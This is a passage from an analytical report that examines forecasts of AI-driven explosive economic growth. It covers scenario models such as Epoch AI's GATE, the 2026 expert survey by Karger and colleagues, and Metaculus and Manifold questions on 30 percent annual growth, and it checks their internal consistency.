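The conversion has a large effect on these results. The eight tasks suggest that AI will be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030, but surveyed workers in cognitive occupations gave a median estimate of 27 percent for the share of their own hours spent on tasks AI will be able to do by then. Using that figure would cut m from 0.44 to about 0.17, which is below the modest scenario's value, and would cut the GDP gain by more than half. The time savings figure, in contrast, may be too low for 2030, because the survey question was about today's AI and the answers leave out any improvement in the meantime.

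A quarter of the runs reached about 10 percent growth because the people surveyed disagree. Each person gave a single answer to each question, so the survey doesn't measure how unsure each of them is. Nobody in it forecast GDP either, so the survey shouldn't be read as a 25 percent chance of double-digit growth.

### GATE

Korinek had already explored such scenarios in a 2024 model of the transition to AGI, built with Donghyun Suh. The model ranks tasks by complexity, and advancing technology automates steadily harder ones. In their scenarios, the long-run outcome depends heavily on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be, because if there is, machines eventually do all of it.

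Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds the engineering and investment behind that process. It covers the world economy, and it calculates AI's abilities from spending on AI instead of taking them as an input. The calculation has three steps:

1. Spending on chips, hardware research and software research produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software. Past studies found that the raw computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months.
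2. The effective compute used to train the largest AI system determines which tasks AI can do. Between a starting point and full automation, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks.
3. The rest of the computing power runs "digital workers" on the automated tasks. They produce output together with people, other capital and a fixed resource such as land. Some of the output then pays for more chips and research.

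For example, suppose automation begins when the largest training run reaches 10²⁸ operations and is complete at 10³⁶. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then automates another eighth of the tasks. In the model, more computing power for running the AI can also make up for a smaller training run. In one of its examples, using a hundred times as much computing power to run the AI has the same effect as using ten times as much to train it.

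As automation spreads, the economy enters the loop in which output from machines funds more machines. Growth can speed up greatly, but it tends to level off after full automation because the model holds technology outside AI constant. Epoch AI made that choice partly for practical reasons. If AI could also speed up research in general, growth would head towards infinity under many settings, and the model's method of finding the best investment plan can't easily handle that. The levelling off is therefore poor evidence that growth would level off in reality.

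The model also assumes that technology outside AI stays constant, which probably makes its growth forecasts too low. Several other assumptions probably make them too high. A single planner makes all the investments and accounts for benefits that private companies would ignore. By default, displaced workers move to new tasks immediately, and AI never runs short of training data. The model also treats physical and cognitive tasks alike, although AI has made less progress with physical ones. Users can weaken the assumptions about the planner and displaced workers, but nobody knows by how much they should.

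Many of the inputs are very uncertain. Users can set them by hand or choose bundles of values, including ones that use the medians, 5th percentiles or 95th percentiles of published estimates. The results of the 5th and 95th percentile bundles are much more extreme than the 5th and 95th percentiles for growth. If just three inputs were independent, the chance that all three fell at or below their 5th percentiles would be 1 in 8,000.

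*GATE* also has an optional setting in which the planner doesn't know whether automation will stop short of completion, but learns more as AI improves. This uncertainty tends to make investment more cautious and automation slower. But the actual path in the model always ends in full automation, so the setting shows how doubt affects investment and doesn't estimate the probability that full automation fails.

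### Putting weights on the scenarios

Korinek and his coauthors assign no probabilities to their three scenarios. If those were the only possible outcomes, the chance of double-digit growth over the year to January 2030 would equal the probability of the extreme scenario. The chance of 30 percent growth would be zero, whatever probabilities a forecaster assigned to the three.

Reality won't match any scenario exactly, so each one needs a range of outcomes around it, and the paper shows how large that range could be. With the same assumptions about AI, GDP in the extreme scenario ends up anywhere from 21 to 43 percent above its no-AI level, depending on the elasticity of capital supply (how much the stock of capital grows when the return on it rises).

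The next table gives an illustration with invented weights for a sceptic and for someone who expects powerful AI soon. Its second row of results assumes that growth falls within a factor of 1.65 of the scenario's figure about two-thirds of the time. For the extreme scenario, that means between about 10 and 27 percent. (The curve is lognormal, with the scenario's growth rate as its median.)

| | Sceptic | Expects powerful AI soon |
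|---|---|---|
| Weight on modest | 60% | 20% |
| Weight on substantial | 35% | 45% |
| Weight on extreme | 5% | 35% |
| Chance of 10% growth, no spread | 5% | 35% |
| Chance of 10% growth, with spread | 9% | 35% |
| Chance of 30% growth, with spread | 0.6% | 4% |

The sceptic's probability of double-digit growth nearly doubles when each scenario allows a range of growth rates, and half of it now comes from the substantial scenario. The other forecaster's probability stays at 35 percent because the cases where the extreme scenario falls short of double-digit growth roughly cancel those where the substantial scenario reaches it.

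The chances of 30 percent growth are much less reliable because they come entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. If the factor were 2.1 instead of 1.65, they would rise to about 1.5 and 8 percent. Better evidence would improve the weights, but it wouldn't settle how far growth could exceed the highest scenario. Karger and colleagues asked experts for weights on their own scenarios in a 2026 survey.

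In the extreme scenario, AI can affect about 80 percent of cognitive work by 2030. The AI Futures Project gives about even odds that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows it down. AI would then surpass the extreme scenario's 2030 capabilities two years early. Slow adoption could still keep growth below 15 percent, but a forecaster who takes these timelines seriously can't treat the extreme scenario as an upper limit.

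Outcomes far below the modest scenario are also possible. The Anthropic Institute's model leaves out catastrophes, financial crises and ordinary recessions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) plots five paths for world GDP per person to 2050, based on earlier studies. They range from modest growth to an intelligence explosion, and one is human extinction. A complete distribution would need to give some probability to such low outcomes.

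### Drawing the inputs at random

A forecaster can use Monte Carlo simulation, which gives each input a probability distribution and runs the model thousands of times, to avoid choosing weights for whole scenarios. Each run draws a date for some level of AI capability from an AI timeline, then draws the other uncertain inputs, such as the speed of adoption, the productivity gain per task and the elasticity of capital supply, and calculates a path for GDP. If 700 of 10,000 runs have growth above 10 percent in a given year, the estimated chance is 7 percent. The runs also cover outcomes between the scenarios and a range of outcomes around each one.

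As with the nine objections to explosive growth, the result depends on how closely the inputs are related. Suppose AI's reach, its adoption and its productivity gain each have a one-in-three chance of taking their extreme-scenario values. All three are extreme in 1 run in 27 if the simulation draws them independently, but in 1 run in 3 if they always move together. The true frequency is probably somewhere in between, because firms will adopt AI faster if it is more useful, but rules and habits can slow the adoption of even very capable systems. The simulation replaces a judgement about three scenarios with many judgements about inputs. These are easier to check one at a time, but they still determine the result.

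More draws also can't produce outcomes that the equations rule out. In the Anthropic Institute's model, people always do the 37.6 percent of work outside cognitive occupations. With σ at 0.5, the earlier formula for stubborn tasks gives 1/0.376², so AI could raise output at most about sevenfold, even if it became infinitely productive at everything else. This limit excludes ordinary growth and the slow gains from research. A sevenfold rise is enough for about seven years of 30 percent growth, but Davidson's tree requires more than ten. A forecaster could run the model a million times and conclude that explosive growth by Davidson's definition is impossible, but that result would follow from the model's omission of robots.

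Korinek also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Davidson and Halperin, and in that paper's model automated research can cause explosive growth. The two models differ mainly in which feedback loops they include, and allowing for uncertainty in one model's inputs doesn't account for the other's results. A forecaster who uses both has to decide how much to trust each.

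## What economists and forecasters expect: the 2026 survey

The scenario models don't assign a probability to each scenario. Karger and colleagues asked several hundred people to estimate how likely each scenario is and to forecast growth in each one and overall. Their forecasts are far below explosive growth. The median economist expects the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in 2045–2049, and by 3.5 percent a year even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030.

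These are forecasts of average US growth over five years, so a boom that ended in 2044 or began in 2050 wouldn't count.

### Who answered

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample has 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, and everyone could win prizes for explaining their forecasts well, so the answers are probably more considered than those in most surveys.

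The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3 percent) finished the survey. The researchers excluded another 26 who didn't meet the criteria for their group. Thirty-eight of 54 superforecasters finished the survey, as did 401 of 1,395 members of the public.

Karger and colleagues describe the 69 respondents as leading economists in their summary, but only two came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates, and 63 percent had never published in the field's top five journals. The other 67 specialised in AI or in growth and technology, which may be more useful here than fame. Respondents were also younger and more often European than the full group of economists invited. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents, and one economist counted about four times as much as the average. This lowered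 the median forecast for 2045–2049 under rapid progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent but left the overall forecast at 2.5 percent.

The researchers also ran seven checks for mistakes and inconsistencies, and asked experts and superforecasters to review any answers that failed. They dropped unrevised answers for only one kind of failure, when a person's overall forecast fell outside the range of their scenario forecasts. For example, someone who expects growth of 2, 3 and 4 percent in the three scenarios can't consistently expect 5 percent overall. A check that compared the overall forecast with the weighted average of the scenario forecasts was so loose that someone who forecast 2.5 percent overall could pass with scenario answers that implied 14 percent.

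The researchers also flagged any growth forecast above 30 percent a year as implausible and possibly a typing error. Respondents could keep their answers, but an expert who expected explosive growth had to stand by that forecast after being asked to reconsider. Revisions and exclusions together lowered some medians slightly. For example, the superforecasters' median for 2045–2049 under rapid progress fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent. We can't tell from the medians whether the process also removed some of the most extreme forecasts.

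### Growth in each scenario

The three scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. Under rapid progress, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, automated researchers finish years of work in months or even days, and robots can do the full range of tasks in advanced factories.

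On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. They were forecasting which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match in 2030. The question also included an earlier group of experts' predictions, about 30, 48 and 22 percent, so the answers weren't fully independent.

| US growth a year, 2045–2049 (medians) | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
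|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under slow progress | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Under moderate progress | 2.8% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Under rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 80 percent interval under rapid progress | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |
| Overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Average probability of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

The economists' answers fit together well. Weighting their three scenario forecasts by the probabilities gives

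0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 = 2.6

which is close to their overall 2.5 percent. The same sum for the AI experts gives 3.7 percent, noticeably more than the 3.0 percent they forecast overall. Medians don't have to combine exactly, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent.

Forecast growth differs so little between the scenarios that the AI timeline hardly affects the overall forecast. An economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise the forecast by only one percentage point. A second survey, from February 2026, supports this. The Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a separate group that it surveys every month. The median economist there gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but the median forecast for growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5 percent in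 both surveys.

The survey's age therefore matters less than it seems. It closed months before METR's report on Anthropic, and many respondents would probably now think rapid AI progress more likely. That alone would raise their growth forecasts by only a fraction of a percentage point. To forecast growth anywhere near 30 percent, they would also have to change their minds about how such AI affects the economy.

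In their written explanations, the most common reason for expecting so little was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to noticeably raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, or expected an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration to cancel out part of the gain. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Davidson had already answered this kind of argument in his exchange with Benjamin Jones.

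The rapid scenario also leaves more room for modest growth than it first appears to. It only requires AI to be as reliable as a human professional and cost no more than one, and it doesn't specify how many robots exist. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth depends heavily on how cheap AI workers are. However, the forecasts are for 15 years later, when such AI would presumably be much cheaper and robots much more numerous. To forecast 3.5 percent growth in 2045–2049, an economist has to believe either that strong obstacles will last for most of those 15 years or that the boom will be over by then. One respondent raised the second possibility, writing that growth would be fastest while firms were adopting AI and would slow once they had finished.

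### The tail above 10 percent

Each person gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for growth overall and for growth under rapid progress. The researchers fitted a normal distribution to each set of three numbers and averaged the curves within each group. They then capped the result at 10 percent growth so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate the variance. The published curves show the total probability of growth above 10 percent but don't separate 11 percent growth from 40 percent, so readers can't recover the odds of explosive growth from them.

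| 2045–2049 | Chance of growth above 10%, overall | Chance of growth above 10% under rapid progress | Top quarter's 90th percentile under rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.9% | 5.0% | 10.0% or more |
| AI experts | 1.4% | 10.4% | 15.9% or more |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 5.6% | 11.9% or more |
| Public | 0.8% | 7.4% | 11.1% or more |

For 2025–2029, the chance of growth above 10 percent is between 1.5 and 3.5 percent under rapid progress, and at most 0.1 percent overall. The last column in the table uses respondents' answers before any capping. A quarter of the AI experts gave growth at least a 10 percent chance of exceeding about 16 percent under rapid progress.

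The fitted curves seem to understate the chance people gave to very fast growth. The economists' 0.9 percent chance of 10 percent growth may therefore not be an upper limit on their odds of explosive growth, even though 30 percent growth can't be more likely than 10 percent growth. In their overall forecasts for 2045–2049, a quarter of the AI experts put their 90th percentile at 10 percent growth or more. Those answers alone imply an average chance of at least 2.5 percent across the group, but the curves give 1.4 percent. A normal curve is symmetric, so it fits badly when someone answers 2, 4 and 12 percent.

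The curves are also inconsistent with each other. The AI experts gave rapid progress a 16.1 percent chance, and their curve for that scenario implies a 10.4 percent chance of growth above 10 percent. Multiplying these gives 1.7 percent, which is more than the 1.4 percent for all scenarios combined. The superforecasters' and the public's figures have the same inconsistency. It could arise if the people who expect the fastest growth under rapid progress also think rapid progress least likely. It could also be another result of fitting one normal curve to beliefs that include a small chance of a very different world.

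Like the 2018 survey of growth experts, the 2026 survey did not ask about outcomes less likely than 10 percent, so any estimate of their probability is an extrapolation that depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the answers. Under rapid progress, the median economist's 50th percentile for growth is 3.5 percent and the 90th is 7 percent. A normal curve through those two points puts the chance of at least 30 percent growth at about 1 in 10²², while a lognormal curve puts it at about 1 in 28,000.

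Some respondents also expected catastrophe, which normal curves fit especially badly. One superforecaster put the chance of human extinction at 40 percent if AGI arrives, and entered −100 percent as the 10th percentile. A normal curve wide enough to cover extinction is equally wide on the upper side, so without a cap, this person's answers could produce a high probability of enormous growth. The cap is a reasonable way to stop a few answers from distorting the averages, even though it removes the outcomes that matter most here.

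### Is the dispute about AI or about its effects?

Published forecasts differ far more than the survey's medians do. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 of them from March 2023 to September 2025. In its table, the extra annual growth expected from AI ranges from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted in Karger et al.).

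The forecasts in his collection support that view. Daron Acemoglu gets 0.07 points by assuming that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to use in 23 percent of those within ten years. That is 4.6 percent of all tasks, and he assumes that labour costs on them fall by 27 percent. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18 percent a year, but in a scenario where machines can do every task within 20 years. Most of the other forecasts are for generative AI much like today's. Goldman Sachs's forecast of an extra 1.5 points of productivity growth a year, for example, left out robots and most physical work.

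The range reflects more than disagreement, because the table mixes productivity with GDP, covers different regions, and combines forecasts with the results of models whose authors don't fully believe them. The 30 percent figure comes from *GATE* with its default settings. Cunningham quotes its lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

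The survey can test Cunningham's claim because everyone forecast growth under the same descriptions of AI. Karger and colleagues split the variance of each group's forecasts into four parts. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios, for which they had no ranges. For the economists' forecasts of GDP growth, the shares are:

| Source of variance | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
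| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the odds of the scenarios | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists about AI's effects contributes about 50 times as much variance as their disagreement about AI progress. The researchers conclude that Cunningham is wrong, at least about their respondents.

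The last two rows of the table depend on a quantity that makes this result almost inevitable. If pᵢ is one economist's probability of rapid progress, and D is the difference between the group's average growth forecast under rapid progress and its average forecast otherwise, then

uncertainty about the scenario = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) × D²

disagreement about the odds = variance of pᵢ × D²

The published figures imply that D is about 1 percentage point for 2025–2029. Disagreement among the economists would have been greatest if half had been certain of rapid progress and half certain it wouldn't happen. The variance of pᵢ would then be 0.25, and disagreement about the odds would contribute about 0.24 to the total variance, still less than the 0.36 from disagreement about effects.

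The researchers' worked example shows how much D matters. Its two invented forecasters expect growth to be roughly 4 to 6 percentage points higher under rapid progress. The scenarios then account for 89 percent of the variance, compared with about 5 percent in the real data.

This is a fair description of the economists who answered. They think rapid progress would make little difference to growth, so its likelihood has little effect on their forecasts. But the result doesn't settle the dispute Cunningham wrote about. These economists' disagreement about effects has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points for 2025–2029 and 1 point for 2045–2049, while the forecasts he collected span 30 points. The two findings are compatible because published forecasts differ mainly in the AI they assume, and economists who assume the same AI still differ by about a point.

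The results for 2045–2049 have another weakness. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so people who agree about 2030 may still disagree about the AI of the 2040s. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every case. Another expected its abilities to level off at some point, and doubted that systems built on language models could ever reach that level. The calculation counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economic effects, even though it comes from a disagreement about AI. The researchers acknowledge that people may have pictured different AI within the same scenario. They think this had little influence because the written explanations departed from the scenarios in similar ways, but that argument is more convincing for 2030 than for 20 years later.

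Capping the forecasts at 10 percent also reduces the measured disagreement. If 37 superforecasters expected growth of 2.5 percent and one expected 32 percent, the variance between them would be 22. Counting the 32 percent as 10 would lower it to 1.4. The total variance of the superforecasters' real forecasts for 2045–2049 is 4.4, including each person's own uncertainty, so without a cap, one person's forecast could easily have added more to the variance than everyone else's combined.

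### The superforecaster who expects 32 percent

Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) is a blog post by one of the superforecasters who took part in the survey. He kept no record of his answers to the main survey, but he gave LEAP a median forecast of 32 percent annual US growth from 2030 to 2050. His 10th percentile was 11 percent and his 90th was 85 percent. Growth of 32 percent a year would make the economy about 260 times as large after 20 years, compared with 1.6 times as large at 2.5 percent.

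If he gave similar answers in the main survey, they barely show in the published curves. If just one of the 35 superforecasters gave growth above 11 percent a 90 percent chance, the group's overall chance of growth above 10 percent would be at least 2.6 percent, but the published figure is 0.4 percent. Either he answered very differently a few months earlier, the consistency checks removed his forecast, or the fitting and capping hid it.

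Bayesian Investor is more optimistic about AI progress than the others, giving a 49 percent chance of rapid progress, 48 percent of moderate and 3 percent of slow. But that explains little of his growth forecast, because he expects AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 is moderate or rapid. He thinks rapid progress would bring this forward by only a few years.

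His main argument rests on the feedback loop that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, in which human-level AI has the same effect as very rapid population growth. Growth would then depend on something like how fast factories can build robots, and he points out that manufacturing can grow much faster than 20 percent a year. So he sees no reason for growth to return to normal once firms have adopted AI.

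He also questions whether AI's abilities can be separated from the speed of its adoption, as the survey's design requires. Old companies may take decades to reorganise around a new technology, but AI that can run a company could start new ones that need few employees and could drive the old ones out of business. In that case, economists who predict slow adoption from the history of electricity are making an assumption about how capable the AI is. This seems a good objection to forecasts for the 2040s, but a weaker one for the next few years, when new companies would still need premises, permits, customers and electricity.

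The weak point of his forecast is its confidence. His 10th percentile is 11 percent, so he gives regulation, war, shortages of materials and a long delay in AI progress together less than a 10 percent chance of holding average growth below that level. Davidson left a 40 percent chance that explosive growth wouldn't follow even after the AI had arrived. The forecast's median is also hard to reach because it is a 20-year average. If growth stayed at 3 percent until 2037, it would have to average 51 percent a year from then until 2050.

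Bayesian Investor suspects that many of those who disagree with him relied too heavily on past growth rates or assumed that AI progress would stop soon after 2030. The researchers think the historical data shown beside each question may also have pulled the forecasts towards ordinary growth. Even economists who imagined an extraordinary future put growth well below 30 percent. One whose best case was a material utopia entered 20 percent, but admitted that such numbers become somewhat meaningless. Another expected unprecedented productivity under rapid progress but thought that natural resources, politics and people's capacity to consume would limit sustainable growth to about 20 percent.

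He also wonders whether the survey missed the people at AI companies who expect the most growth. The researchers sent about 2,200 invitations to industry professionals, including some duplicates, and only 30 people finished. Perhaps those who had seen AI make the least difference were the most willing to spend eight hours on a survey. LEAP is a partial check, because the institute recruited its members separately and some of them work at the leading AI companies. The median AI expert in LEAP forecast 6.0 percent growth for 2045–2049 under rapid progress, compared with 5.3 percent in the main survey, and a quarter forecast about 11 percent or more. That suggests the main survey missed some optimism, but not a large group who expect 30 percent growth. However, LEAP may have missed the same people if they were too busy for either survey.

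Bayesian Investor, one of the 38 superforecasters who took part, thinks that many of the survey's forecasts will prove too low by a factor of about ten. His median date for AI's effects on the wider economy to become obvious is early 2030, so the forecasts for 2025–2029 will do little to show who is right. The superforecasters' title doesn't settle whether he or the other 37 are right either, since most of them earned it in a tournament on geopolitical questions, and nobody has a track record of forecasting growth 20 years ahead.

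## Forecasting-platform questions on 30 percent growth

Unlike the 2026 survey, two public forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, ask directly about 30 percent growth. Their users consider it far more likely than the survey's medians suggest. Metaculus users enter probabilities or date ranges and earn points for accuracy, and the headline figure is a median of their answers. Manifold users use a play currency called mana to trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share's price serves as the event's probability.

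### What Metaculus asks

In November 2025, 174 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that world GDP will "grow by at least 30.0% in any of the subsequent 15 years" if human-level artificial intelligence is developed at 58 percent. This is the question closest to Davidson's conditional probability. The forecast is close to his 60 percent and to Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds, but the question requires only one year of such growth, while Davidson's tree requires more than ten. Many of these forecasters have probably read Davidson's report or the review, so the agreement isn't independent support.

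Metaculus also asks, without any condition about AI, for the year in which world real GDP will "first exceed 130% of its highest level from any previous year". A third question concerns the lag between AGI and 25 percent growth. William Kiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?* (2020) has a lower threshold, since doubling in four years takes average growth of 19 percent a year.

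| Metaculus forecast | October 2025 | Newest available |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 30% growth in some year within 15 years of human-level AI | 58% (174 forecasters) | 58% (174, November 2025) |
| First year with GWP at 130% of its earlier peak | January 2055 (114) | October 2059 (114, February 2026) |
| Years from AGI to 25% growth | 3.4 (65) | 3.4 (69, July 2026) |
| Chance that output doubles in four years before 2050 | 43% (92) | 40% (94, June 2026) |

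The February 2026 date comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of Metaculus. The forecast's quartiles were August 2038 and 2134, so it gave a 25 percent chance of such growth within about 12 years and the same chance that it would take more than a century.

### Testing the answers against an AI timeline

Suppose human-level AI is the only route to 30 percent growth. With the October 2025 figures, the chance of such AI by January 2055 would then have to be about

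0.50 / 0.58 = 0.86

Metaculus's timeline for AGI roughly meets this requirement. In June 2026 the median date was February 2033 and the upper quartile was June 2041. If a lognormal curve fits the rest of the distribution, those figures imply an 89 percent chance of AGI by 2055. By a later reading, taken between July and October 2026 and based on about 1,900 forecasters, the median had moved to its current date of November 2030 and the upper quartile to October 2036, which implies a 93 percent chance. Multiplying these chances by 58 percent gives a 51 or 54 percent chance of 30 percent growth by 2055, very close to the 50 percent that forecasters gave directly.

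Allowing for a lag changes this only slightly. If growth always took ten years to reach 30 percent, the AI would have to arrive by 2045, and the June timeline would give 47 percent.

The definition of the AI matters much more. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, one of Metaculus's four conditions for AGI is a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio. A system could pass that Turing test and still be too expensive or too limited to do most jobs. In April 2026, seven traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 percent chance that the system that settles Metaculus's question won't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. If such a system had only a 40 percent chance of leading to 30 percent growth, the newest timeline would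 imply a 37 percent chance of that growth by 2055, and the test would fail.

It also fails with the platform's timeline for transformative AI. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) had an upper quartile of May 2059, meaning a 75 percent chance of transformative AI by then. Multiplying that by 58 percent gives at most a 44 percent chance of 30 percent growth by May 2059, yet the median date for such growth was October 2050. The mismatch may be an artefact, because AI that transforms the world should be more likely to cause explosive growth than AI that matches people. By June 2026 the median for transformative AI was June 2039, more than eight years after the newest median for AGI.

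The test also combines answers from different people. At most one in ten of those who forecast the date of AGI also forecast growth after human-level AI, and this group may have different timelines from the rest. The result also depends on whether the median or the mean is used. In autumn 2024, when 165 people had answered Barnett's question about growth after human-level AI, the median was 57 percent and the mean was 51.7 percent. The required chance of AI by the date in question is 88 percent using the median and 97 percent using the mean.

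A stricter check doesn't require an AI timeline. If 30 percent growth could come only within 15 years of human-level AI, its probability could not exceed 58 percent, even if the AI were certain to arrive. But in October 2025 forecasters gave 30 percent growth a 75 percent chance by 2123. At least 17 percentage points must therefore come from growth without human-level AI, or from growth that starts more than 15 years after it. Both are possible, but 17 points is a lot for people who also expect the lag between AI and growth to be three or four years.

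The lag forecasts have a similar problem. Their upper quartile in October 2025 was 13.7 years, which implies a 75 percent chance of 25 percent growth within 14 years of AGI, compared with 58 percent for 30 percent growth within 15 years. Few people can think it very likely that growth will pass 25 percent but stop before 30. More likely, some forecasters answered the lag question as if the boom were certain to happen.

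The question's introduction may have encouraged this. Its author, a user called nostramus, quoted Cotra's definition of transformative AI, including the conclusion that world output would more than double within four years of such AI arriving. The median lag has been between 3.4 and 5.1 years in every reading since 2024. Forecasters may have anchored on the four-year figure, or had in mind AI that transforms growth by definition.

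### The same event at different odds

Other questions on the two platforms cover the same 30 percent event with different deadlines. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2035?* stood at 25 percent in May 2025, with 44 traders. Growth is also measured from the highest previous output, after inflation. The creator will rely mainly on World Bank, IMF and UN figures but can exclude any source that seems unreliable. One trader asked how anyone could expect growth to triple from the 9 percent recorded in 2021. Another replied that growth that year was only 2.6 percent when measured from the earlier peak, and that the market was about something like a new industrial revolution.

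The market for the same event before 2043 stood at 45 percent in July 2025, according to Manifold. That deadline comes from a bet between Barnett and the economist Bryan Caplan, which is also the subject of Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024). Forecasters there gave Caplan an 85 percent chance of winning, so the implied chance of 30 percent growth is at most 15 percent. Caplan writes in *Explosive Growth Bet* that the bet is off if either man dies, so some of the 15 percent may reflect that possibility instead.

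The widest disagreement is over the rest of the century. In August 2026, 52 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* gave a median of 11.3 percent for the highest annual growth before 2100. The upper quartile was 28.9 percent, which implies a chance below 25 percent that growth reaches 30 percent in any year this century.

| Deadline | Source | Chance of 30% growth in some year | People | Date of reading |
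|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | Manifold | 25% | 44 | May 2025 |
| December 2035 | Metaculus, date of 130% | 25% | 114 | October 2025 |
| Before 2043 | Metaculus, Caplan's bet | At most 15% | 43 | November 2025 |
| Before 2043 | Manifold | 45% | 30 | July 2025 |
| January 2055 | Metaculus, date of 130% | 50% | 114 | October 2025 |
| 2100 | Metaculus, highest growth | Below 25% | 52 | August 2026 |

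The chance should rise as the deadline gets later, but it falls twice, so no single person could consistently hold all these views. Some of the change reflects news between the readings, but the two Metaculus forecasts from October and November 2025 were only weeks apart. A reader quoting one of these numbers as "what forecasters think" could choose anything from 15 to 45 percent for 2043.

Another Metaculus question bears on how suddenly growth would speed up. In June 2025, *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) had a median of December 2052, two years later than the July 2025 median for 30 percent growth. The 6 percent date is later even though a decade averaging 6 percent sounds much easier to reach than a single year at 30. One year at 30 percent and nine at 3.6 percent also average 6 percent, so the two dates would nearly coincide if growth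 jumped from its present rate straight past 30 percent.

Forecasters consider a jump plausible. In April 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) gave only a 57 percent chance that output will double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Those on Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete* (2022) gave a 61 percent chance that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. The 57 percent is higher than the 43 percent chance of any four-year doubling before 2050, so forecasters probably assumed that output eventually doubles that fast. The forecast of the century's highest growth contradicts a jump, because half of its probability lies between 7.2 and 28.9 percent.

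Forecasts of growth just after AGI are also hard to reconcile with the short lag. In June 2025, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI* (2024) had a median forecast of 9.4 percent average annual growth and an upper quartile of 23.3 percent. By the second half of 2026, these had fallen to 7.4 and 11.6 percent, with 35 forecasters. If the average covers all five years, one year at 25 percent and four at 3 percent would produce 7.1 percent, so the medians are just about compatible, but they imply a boom that lasts a single year. If growth reached 25 percent in the fourth year and stayed there, the average would be 11.3 percent, close to the later upper quartile.

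### Growth of 10,000 percent

Manifold also has a question about a far more extreme event, *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000% in a single year*, which would require output to become more than a hundred times as large. In April 2025, 14 traders put the chance at 3 percent before 2027, 14 percent before 2035, 22 percent before 2050 and 35 percent before 2100.

Any year with 10,000 percent growth also has 30 percent growth, so 10,000 percent growth can't be more likely. In July 2025, Manifold's markets for each happening before 2027 were both at 3 percent. Taken literally, these prices mean that if growth passed 30 percent by then, it was certain to pass 10,000 percent too. For 2035, the prices were 14 percent for 10,000 percent growth and 25 percent for 30 percent growth, which imply a 56 percent chance that growth would pass 10,000 percent if it passed 30 percent.

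Someone who expects superintelligence to transform the economy very quickly might accept those odds, and Robin Hanson's forecast of output doubling every two weeks would support them. In the comments, one trader said such growth could come only from an intelligence explosion. Another thought it physically impossible to expand mining, processing and transport a hundredfold in a year.

Beliefs about superintelligence can't explain the other prices. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* gave a 10 percent chance that output would be ten times as large by 2035. A hundredfold rise before 2035 was priced higher, at 14 percent, even though it would guarantee the tenfold rise unless output collapsed again. In September, Manifold traders gave a 28 percent chance that world growth would exceed 21 percent at any time this century, although other traders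 had given hundredfold growth before 2100 a 35 percent chance.

Traders could have profited from these contradictions. At the 2035 prices, a "yes" share in tenfold growth cost 10 mana and a "no" share in hundredfold growth cost 86, for a total of 96. Barring a collapse, at least one of them would pay 100, a sure profit of 4 mana. But the trader might have to wait ten years, which makes the return about 0.4 percent a year. Even a small purchase could also move the prices enough to remove the profit.

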